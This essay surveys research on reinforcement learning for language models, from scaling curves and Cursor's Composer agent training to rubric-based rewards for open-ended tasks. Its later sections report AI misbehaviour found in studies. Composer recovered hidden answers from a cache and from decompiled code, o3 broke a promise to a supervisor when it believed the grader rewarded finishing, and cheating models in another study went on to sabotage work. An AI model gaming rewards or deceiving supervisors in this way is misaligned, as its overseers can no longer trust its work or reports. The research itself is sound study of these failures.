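RL's shortage of information does not by itself explain its poor returns, although Ord writes that the two fit together. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve would be further to the right on the chart but just as steep. For the curve to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on.

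Longer attempts could have this effect, and R1-Zero's answers got longer throughout training. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, the total compute needed grows with the square of that number. A developer with 100 times more compute could then run only 10 times as many attempts. Developers could reduce this problem by limiting the length of attempts, at least on tasks that don't need long ones.

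The argument that RL provides little information for the compute it uses is strongest for inherently long tasks. Attempting to manage a month-long project would use far more compute than attempting a maths problem, but a single pass or fail at the end would still provide at most one bit of information. Exactly how much RL compute is needed to match the gain from a given amount of inference compute is much less certain.

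### Scaling curves from controlled runs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 100,000 hours on an older chip to train R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute it had spent on pretraining. Khatri and colleagues trained models mainly on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

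$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R(C) is the success rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours. With B = 1, it scores 40% at that point, 56% after 10,000 GPU-hours and just under 60% after 100,000.

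Early results in a stable run predicted later ones well. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised the ceiling, though they slowed progress at first. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer who chose a method from a short test could easily pick the wrong one.

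These results support Epoch AI's view that one company's early charts are a poor guide to what later methods can do. They also suggest that a straight line like Ord's is too optimistic for very long runs, because a given model eventually stops improving on a given set of problems. Developers can raise that limit by changing the model. For example, a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute.

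### Pretraining changes what RL is worth

Ord compared RL and pretraining as alternative ways to spend money, but each can make the other more valuable. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), using chess because it was practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and used RL to train them on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

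The models that predicted human moves best also solved the most puzzles after a given amount of RL. Models that had trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text.

In the chess experiments, the best split of compute between pretraining and RL shifted towards RL as the budget grew. For the model with 20 million parameters, RL's share rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, RL on a poorly pretrained model wasted compute. Once the model was good enough, more pretraining brought smaller gains, and additional compute was better used for RL. RL's advantage also depended on how many attempts the model could make. On pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, additional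 pretraining often helped more than RL.

This is evidence against a simple forecast that RL's share of spending must shrink as budgets grow. It is a weak guide to the right share for a frontier model, because even the largest budget Shen and colleagues extrapolated to was about 10,000 times smaller than the pretraining budgets Ord discusses. The experiments also measured a single skill, solving chess puzzles, so they can't show whether moving money from pretraining to RL would make a model less broadly capable.

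### Depth without breadth

Ord thinks the main drawback of RL's shortage of information is a loss of breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody set out to teach, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, users kept discovering abilities that the developers had not known about. RL's biggest successes have been in mathematics and programming, which companies chose to train on. As RL's role grows, Ord expects models to keep getting better at the tasks they train on, as the specialist game agents did, but with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. A high score on a targeted benchmark would then be weaker evidence of a model's general ability than it used to be.

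The number of bits a model learns from a reward does not settle whether RL will become general, because bits differ in how widely they are useful. A habit of checking one's work may take few bits to learn and help in every field, while the plots of a thousand novels take many bits and help with little else. Pretraining may also be broad mainly because the text covers so many subjects, rather than because learning about one subject improves the others. In that case, RL could become broad in the same way if developers built rewards for enough different kinds of work.

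In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They then tested both models on mathematics, programming, planning and general knowledge to see how far the effects spread. Both got better at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one improved and the other got worse. When the team added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, the model improved at programming but not at everything else.

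Supervised fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions generally damaged other skills more than RL did, especially in Gemma, which was trained on solutions written by a Qwen model. But the supervised version of Qwen beat both RL versions on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating choosing a strategy from carrying it out. RL makes a model more likely to use the strategies that succeed on the training problems. Its performance on another task improves if the same strategies work there and declines if the task needs one that RL has made rare. For example, a model that learns to solve every problem by algebra could get worse at puzzles that require a systematic search.

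To check this, the team compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. RL therefore narrowed the model's usual range of methods but made some rare ones common enough to show up.

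Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict the results of longer training. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. A company can therefore estimate what more RL will do for the subject it trains on, but it has to test the effect on other subjects.

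These findings fit Ord's forecast better than the hope that practice in mathematics will improve reasoning everywhere. But both models were trained on only one or two subjects, for a few hundred steps. If a model gets worse at a task because the strategies it needs there earned no rewards in training, a wider mixture of training tasks should reduce the damage, and might produce a model that chooses well among many strategies. Testing this requires training environments for far more kinds of work than school mathematics and programming contests.

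## Training agents in simulated workplaces, 2025–2026

To train a model on a school mathematics problem, a developer needs only the question and the answer. An agent that is learning bookkeeping or programming also needs somewhere to practise. Developers therefore build RL environments, which here means simulated workplaces where a model can use software, make mistakes and start again. These are two invented examples:

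| Part | Bookkeeping | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Flag every invoice we paid twice in March" | "Let customers use discount codes" |
| Tools | Email, a spreadsheet and an accounting program | A file editor, a search tool and a command line |
| Starting state | Made-up company files that contain three double payments | The code of an online shop without discount codes |
| Scoring program | Compares the flagged invoices with the three double payments | Tries out several discount codes |
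| Reset | Restores the original files | Restores the original code |

A model that answers a mathematics problem gets no response until it has finished. In an environment, it picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) writes the probability of the i-th action as

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, y_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, y_{i-1})$$

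where x is the task, each a is an earlier action and each y is what the tools returned. The result of the attempt is the state in which the model leaves the environment. A bookkeeping model that writes "I flagged all three" therefore earns nothing unless the flags are there.

Methods such as GRPO depend on resetting the simulated workplace before each attempt, because they compare several attempts at the same task. If the first attempt deleted a spreadsheet and the second had to start without it, their scores would not reliably show which attempt was better.

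### Removing a feature and asking for it back

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the training of the agent's models, called Composer, is unusually well documented. One way the company produces practice tasks is feature deletion, which it describes in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*:

1. Cursor starts with a codebase (all the files that make up a program) that has a large set of tests.
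2. An agent deletes code and files so that a particular feature disappears but the rest of the program still works.
3. The model in training receives what is left and has to rebuild the feature.
4. The tests for that feature provide the reward.

Suppose the codebase runs an online shop and the agent removes support for discount codes. The shop still takes orders, but the tests that apply a 10% discount or reject an expired code now fail. The model has to find out how the shop calculates prices, decide where discounts belong, and write the missing feature. Its solution can look quite different from the original as long as the tests pass.

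Developers can create training tasks with little work by deleting a feature from an existing program and having the model rebuild it, because someone has already written the tests and the original code proves that a solution exists. They can make a task harder by deleting a larger feature. However, the tests define the feature in advance, so the model gets little practice in deciding what a program ought to do.

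Cursor needed more tasks because Composer began to solve most of its training problems during RL. A method like GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt succeeds. The company therefore selected and created harder tasks as training went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

### Composer 2: more prediction, then RL

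Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an openly available 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Before any RL, Cursor continued pretraining the model, mostly on code. It used passages of up to 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then raised the limit to 256,000, and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

Cursor used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test whether continued pretraining helped RL. It gave three copies a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess, and Cursor's result extends it to agents that edit real codebases. But three copies of one model can't show how far the pattern continues, and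 because the test stopped after a fixed number of steps, it can't show whether more pretraining raises the reward a model can eventually reach or only lets it reach the same reward sooner.

Cursor then trained Composer 2 in copies of its editor, with the tools the model would have after release. The model made a group of attempts at each task, and the algorithm favoured the better ones, much as in GRPO. Cursor removed the divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, both of which Liu and colleagues had criticised. The second division matters more when the reward includes style as well as correctness. Suppose eight attempts all produce working code, but four earn 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because their comments are untidy. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had worked and four had failed.

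Cursor also charged the model for effort. The penalty for using x units of effort, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the first 3 units cost 2 points, while going from 99 to 102 units costs only 0.3. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on an easy request and a weak one to cut short a long job. One habit it learned was to make several tool calls at once.

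A long job can produce more text than a model can process at once. When this happens, Composer 2 summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so if a summary omits something important and the job then fails, training makes that kind of summary less likely.

RL raised both Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. The best score could also have risen because the model became more reliable on problems it had rarely solved before. Yue and colleagues found that RL reduced the number of problems that much smaller models could solve, but only when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts. The Composer 2 result contradicts theirs only if it holds for that many attempts.

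### Learning from live sessions

Cursor continues to update Composer after simulated training ends and people are using the model. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, described this process on a podcast. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article on the discussion, 张 reports that Cursor tests a new version on its internal benchmark every five hours, releasing it if the score has improved and discarding it otherwise.

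Training on real users' requests is much closer to what Vandergrift and colleagues call learning after deployment than to solving a simulator. A real user makes a request once, in a project that keeps changing, so the developer can't easily collect eight attempts from the same starting point. A bad attempt also wastes the user's time. Testing each version before release protects users from updates that make the model worse overall, but only if the benchmark measures what got worse.

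Frequent updates have another drawback. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small rounds of supervised fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, models start to lose earlier abilities. RL preserves more because it changes the weights less, but this also means it can add only a little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, so developers have to pretrain a new one. If they are right, live RL is a good way to adapt a model to its users but can't replace pretraining.

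### RL's share of training compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would soon catch up with the frontier of total training compute. After that, it could grow only as fast as companies' whole training budgets.

Post-training compute had already risen from under 2% of pretraining compute for InstructGPT to 3.75% for R1-Zero and roughly 100% for Grok 4. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* stated that the model's post-training had used more compute than pretraining its base model. Cursor had scaled up RL 20-fold from Composer 1 while keeping the same pretrained model. If nearly all the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must have used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

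Composer 1.5 shows that RL can become the larger part of a training run, but it is only indirect evidence for Epoch AI's forecast. The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute depends on how much compute went into the base model. A company that specialises an existing model can use more compute than a modest pretraining run did without approaching the amount used for frontier models. Post-training can also include stages other than RL.

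Scores on three tests in Cursor's report on Composer 2 give some idea of what the extra RL achieved. CursorBench is the company's own test, made from its engineers' coding sessions. The other two are public. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing, and Terminal-Bench tests working at a command line.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
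| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

A 20-fold increase is about 1.3 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase in RL added 5 to 7 points. That is well below the 16 points Ord calculated for o1 on the AIME, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The step from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 combined a new starting model, more pretraining and new RL. It added about 17 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the earlier step had added 9. These scores can't separate the effects of the three changes, but they are a reason not to credit RL with all of Composer's progress.

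Cursor said in its announcement of Composer 2.5 that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This plan doesn't suggest that Cursor expects to rely on RL alone either.

RL can also contribute less to a model's ability than its share of training spending suggests. In the podcast discussion that 张 summarises, Millidge estimated that "mid-training", a stage of prediction on large amounts of synthetic reasoning, takes a model 80% of the way to its final level. RL then refines the model's choice of strategy. This is a practitioner's estimate and may not hold for every model, but it fits the finding that an opening such as "Okay" can bring out much of a base model's ability on easier problems.

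### What the practice costs

Training agents in simulated workplaces takes more infrastructure than training on mathematics problems, where a checker only has to compare two numbers. For Composer 2, Cursor gave every attempt at a task its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that can run a full set of programming tools and a web browser. Its system can start more than 500 environments per second in each cluster of machines and manage hundreds of thousands at once. Cursor also ran a copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search would behave as they do for customers. It restricted the agents' internet access to limit their effect on the outside world.

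Attempts are also slow. A long one can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model has to wait while programs run. Suppose most attempts in a batch take five minutes and one takes an hour. If training started only after all of them had finished, the processors would sit mostly idle for 55 minutes. Cursor therefore runs training and practice at the same time.

Under this arrangement, some attempts come from an older version of the model than the one they are used to update, which makes learning partly off-policy and less stable. Cursor reduces the problem by updating the model's weights during an attempt, so that at least the later actions come from a recent version. It also saves snapshots of the environments, including their memory, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy hours of work.

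Small technical choices can ruin a training run. When Cursor used a faster, approximate division to compress numbers to four bits, training broke down after about a hundred steps. Irpan complained in 2018 that RL failures were hard to diagnose, and eight years later RL still seems to need more care than training by ordinary prediction.

Designing the scoring takes the most judgement. Composer 2's reward covered correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with separate penalties for bad habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. The model still developed unwanted behaviour. At one point it began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

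As the models improved, they found more sophisticated ways to cheat. Cursor gives two examples from Composer 2.5's synthetic tasks. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data. It worked out the cache's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, the part that specifies the function's inputs. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of another company's software.

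This counts as reward hacking because the task was meant to teach the model to write the missing code, and it found traces of the answer instead, though an engineer who had lost some source code might be praised for doing the same. Deleting the cache would prevent this, but other languages and tools leave different traces. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents. A company that wants to cover law, accounting and medicine would need people who can recognise the equivalent tricks in each field, so the cost of RL depends on the range of work as well as the amount of compute.

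Another weakness of a single score for a long attempt is that one failed tool call among hundreds hardly affects it. Cursor therefore also gave Composer 2.5 written hints about particular mistakes.

### Does practice in one workplace help in another?

Cursor trains Composer in the editor where people will use it, on tasks that resemble their requests, so that it relies as little as possible on skills transferring from one setting to another. The company designed its benchmark, CursorBench, to resemble those requests too. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public bug-fixing tests, and the median description is only 390 characters long. In one task, a user complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to search the logs, ignore unrelated warnings, and discover that the fault lies in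 a tool that translates the code.

The scores in the table suggest that some of what Composer learns is specific to this setting. On both public tests, Kimi K2.5 was within a point of Composer 1.5 when Cursor ran it with Cursor's tools, but on CursorBench it was 8 points behind. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 raised its score by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot had reported a SWE-bench Multilingual score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with different tools, and the last gain would be less than a point if measured from that score.

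Some of Composer 2's training transferred, since the model improved on a public command-line test that, as Cursor notes, contains abstract puzzles such as working out chess moves. But all three tests involve programming or a closely related skill, so they can't show whether an agent that has practised programming becomes better at bookkeeping.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, did slightly better than the specialist Composer 2 on all three tests in early 2026 when Cursor ran it with its own tools, scoring 63.9 on CursorBench. Composer 2's main advantage was that it cost less to run. Training on one company's environments was therefore an efficient way to get a strong coding agent, but not the only way.

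The choice of environments may matter as much as their number. *River AI Recipe Boosts Terminal Agent Generalization 106%* (Voss, 2026) describes a method for training command-line agents that filters out less useful environments and rewards intermediate reasoning as well as finished tasks. It improved generalisation on Terminal-Bench-Lite by 106% while using fewer than 30% of the environments that an earlier method needed. This relative gain is hard to judge without the starting score, because a rise from 5% to 10.3% would also be a gain of 106%. The agents also trained and took the test at a command line, so the result shows transfer between similar tasks.

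According to Voss, River's developers hypothesise that RL changes how an agent selects and orders skills it learned in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues, who found that RL made some strategies more common and others rarer, offer a similar explanation. If the hypothesis is right, training should transfer well between jobs that combine the same skills in similar ways, and poorly to jobs that need a skill the agent did not learn in pretraining.

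Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount a well-known experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so either behaviour earned the full reward. Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of problem more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, training agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that conspicuous features of the environments drove how the agents generalised. Similarly, if the correct figures were in the newest file in every training task, an office agent could learn to pick the newest file instead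 of looking for the correct figures.

Steady progress on a benchmark is weak evidence of transfer. In the podcast discussion, O'Neill suggested that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during RL, and that averaging over dozens of tasks makes these jumps look like smooth improvement. He also thought that some progress came from models extending their skills to longer tasks. The two explanations can't be distinguished from an average, so a developer would have to hold back whole kinds of work from training and see whether the model got better at them.

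In the same discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge described the pessimistic possibility that AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, yet still struggle with real work. He considered this unlikely and said that RL already produces some generalisation in practice. His view carries some weight because he trains models, but it is not a measurement.

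### The strategy that works everywhere

If narrow practice teaches narrow habits, an obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of environments. Suppose a training run produces 100,000 successful attempts. In a single environment, a trick that works only there could be reinforced 100,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick is reinforced at most 100 times, while a strategy that works in all of them can still be reinforced 100,000 times. Training on varied environments therefore favours general strategies, such as checking one's work.

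Another general strategy is to work out what the grader (the program or model that scores the attempts) rewards and produce that. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, proposes that more varied RL makes this "reward-seeking" more likely to emerge. In the essay's model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold fall in its starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor. If the hypothesis is right, varying the training tasks to improve transfer could also make models more likely to aim for whatever their graders reward.

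Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during RL. The team tested it on several RL pipelines. They aim to find which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

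Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to help and a model seeking a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic articles and other documents stating, for example, that graders prefer one way of writing a Python loop and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. They used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

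Their measure is the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here f is one way of writing the loop and ¬f is the other. G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the developer, or another authority, prefers ¬f. If the first copy uses f 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap.

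The team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap tended to grow as training continued. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing the job. The model promised a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to complete its task.

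| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that valued honesty would have been reassured. The documents about finishing the job didn't make the late version much more dishonest, since 87% was close to how often it broke its promise before the team changed its beliefs. The documents about honesty greatly improved its behaviour.

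The team's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes checks on the method. The researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the test correctly identified each of them on short Python tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

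These results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one long RL run. They don't test whether varied tasks encourage it, because the team compared earlier and later versions from the same run, not runs with more and less varied tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the growth by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform for reward-seeking to spread, or the effect may depend on the model.

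Learning to cheat in one environment sometimes leads models to misbehave in other ways. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Preventing the cheating also stopped the other misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training based on human feedback. The models in that study had also been fine-tuned on synthetic documents, whereas *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which compares several studies of this effect, reports experiments with RL alone that produced cheating without such extreme behaviour.

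## Tasks whose results no program can check, 2025–2026

Most work can't be checked against a known answer. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but it can't check whether health advice is sound or a story is moving. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended, such as writing, advice and explanation. If RL works only where a program can check the result, it will stay a tool for mathematics, code and a few similar fields.

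RLHF was an earlier way to train models on tasks whose results no program can check, but its reward model gives a single overall score without showing the reasons for it. Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a piece of work. Schools have long marked essays this way (Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026). *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes RL with rubrics as increasingly the default method for open-ended tasks.

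### From a checklist to a reward

Training with a rubric usually works like this:

1. An expert or a strong language model writes criteria for one particular question and gives each a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. A judge model, which is another language model, reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria the answer met and divides by the total weight. The result is the reward, and GRPO makes the better answers more likely.

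In symbols, the reward for an answer is

$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

where each w is a weight and each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone writes that their calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and asks what to do. An invented rubric might mark two answers as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
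|---|---|---|---|
| Says this could be a blood clot and needs a doctor today | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Says to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about other risks, such as recent surgery | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions less serious causes, such as a strained muscle | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids recommending massage | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.74 | 0.51 |

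Each answer meets three criteria, but A scores higher because it gets the urgent points right. If a correct answer had to meet all five criteria, both would fail, and comparing them would give GRPO no training signal. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues call this advantage of rubrics partial credit in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. The example rubric also has a loophole, since a blank answer would score 0.23 for not recommending massage.

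### The first results, in medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The team tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and the science model on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond.

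The main rival method also used RL, but its judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. Its judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked slightly better than the fixed weighted sum. Using the same generic rubric for every question worked less well.

A smaller experiment compared more methods, using 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing:

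| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge rates answers from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares answers with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

RL beat imitation by a wide margin here, even when the judge had no rubric. Much of the further gain came from giving the judge expert knowledge. A reference answer alone added about 8 points, and turning it into a rubric added 4 more. Developers entering a new field will therefore still need experts, or at least good answers to work from.

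In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final test, so the model's higher scores may partly reflect that grader's biases rather than better answers. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reliable evidence because each question has a correct answer, but it is much smaller.

### From open-ended requests to law, ethics and mysteries

Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics had mixed effects on other subjects. In *QUBRIC* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only on open-ended requests and tested whether its reasoning about law, moral problems and stories improved.

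The team observed that vague questions produce vague rubrics, since nobody can list everything a good answer to "explain machine learning" must contain. When they had a model make such requests more specific, it often added references to guidelines or documents that did not exist, and every answer then failed. To solve this, they collected key points from the answers of four stronger models and rewrote each request as a realistic scenario in which one or two of those points were the right answer. They then compared a stronger model's answer with that of the model being trained and turned what was missing into criteria.

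The team also tried to put the knowledge needed for marking into the criteria. A judge can easily check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but has to know the science to check whether the explanation is "scientifically accurate".

| Training after the supervised stage | Moral reasoning | Legal reasoning | Reasoning about stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
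| None | 50.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| RL on mathematics, with a length penalty | 48.7 | 54.0 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
| Rubric RL on the original requests | 53.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 58.1 |
| Rubric RL on the rewritten requests | 56.6 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 62.7 |

The story questions have fixed answers, so the model could not have gained 4 points on them by pleasing a judge. For the other two tests, the team used a different judge than in training. On the legal test, scores rose most on open-ended writing tasks (12.6 points) and least on case analysis that depends on knowing the law (3.2 points), which suggests that the model learned a way of reasoning rather than more facts.

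This is some of the better evidence that RL can teach skills that transfer, but each score comes from a single run. The model also learned partly from the stronger models' key points, so the results are not due to RL alone.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

Models can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, as they did with RLHF's reward models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the answers using the same rubrics. On medical questions, the weak judge agreed with this panel on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

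Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving.

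Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or said something on roughly the right topic. In the calf example, such a judge might accept an answer that lists chest pain and breathlessness as symptoms but never mentions an ambulance.

Better judging would not have fixed the flaws in the rubrics. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

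The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding faults. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same problem. Removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics did not change the HealthBench score, perhaps because the model that wrote those criteria could not predict the mistakes that mattered.

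This evidence is also limited, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once and the overall preferences came from AI models, not doctors. But the results are a good reason to be careful with HealthBench. The strong-judge model's score on it was still rising even though the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the untrained model's answers there too.

### Why many wrong rewards do little harm

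In September, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small Qwen models on health, legal and financial questions using a range of judges, then had three expensive frontier models mark the results. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, came within about 1 point of the best judge on average. Marking 1,000 health tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

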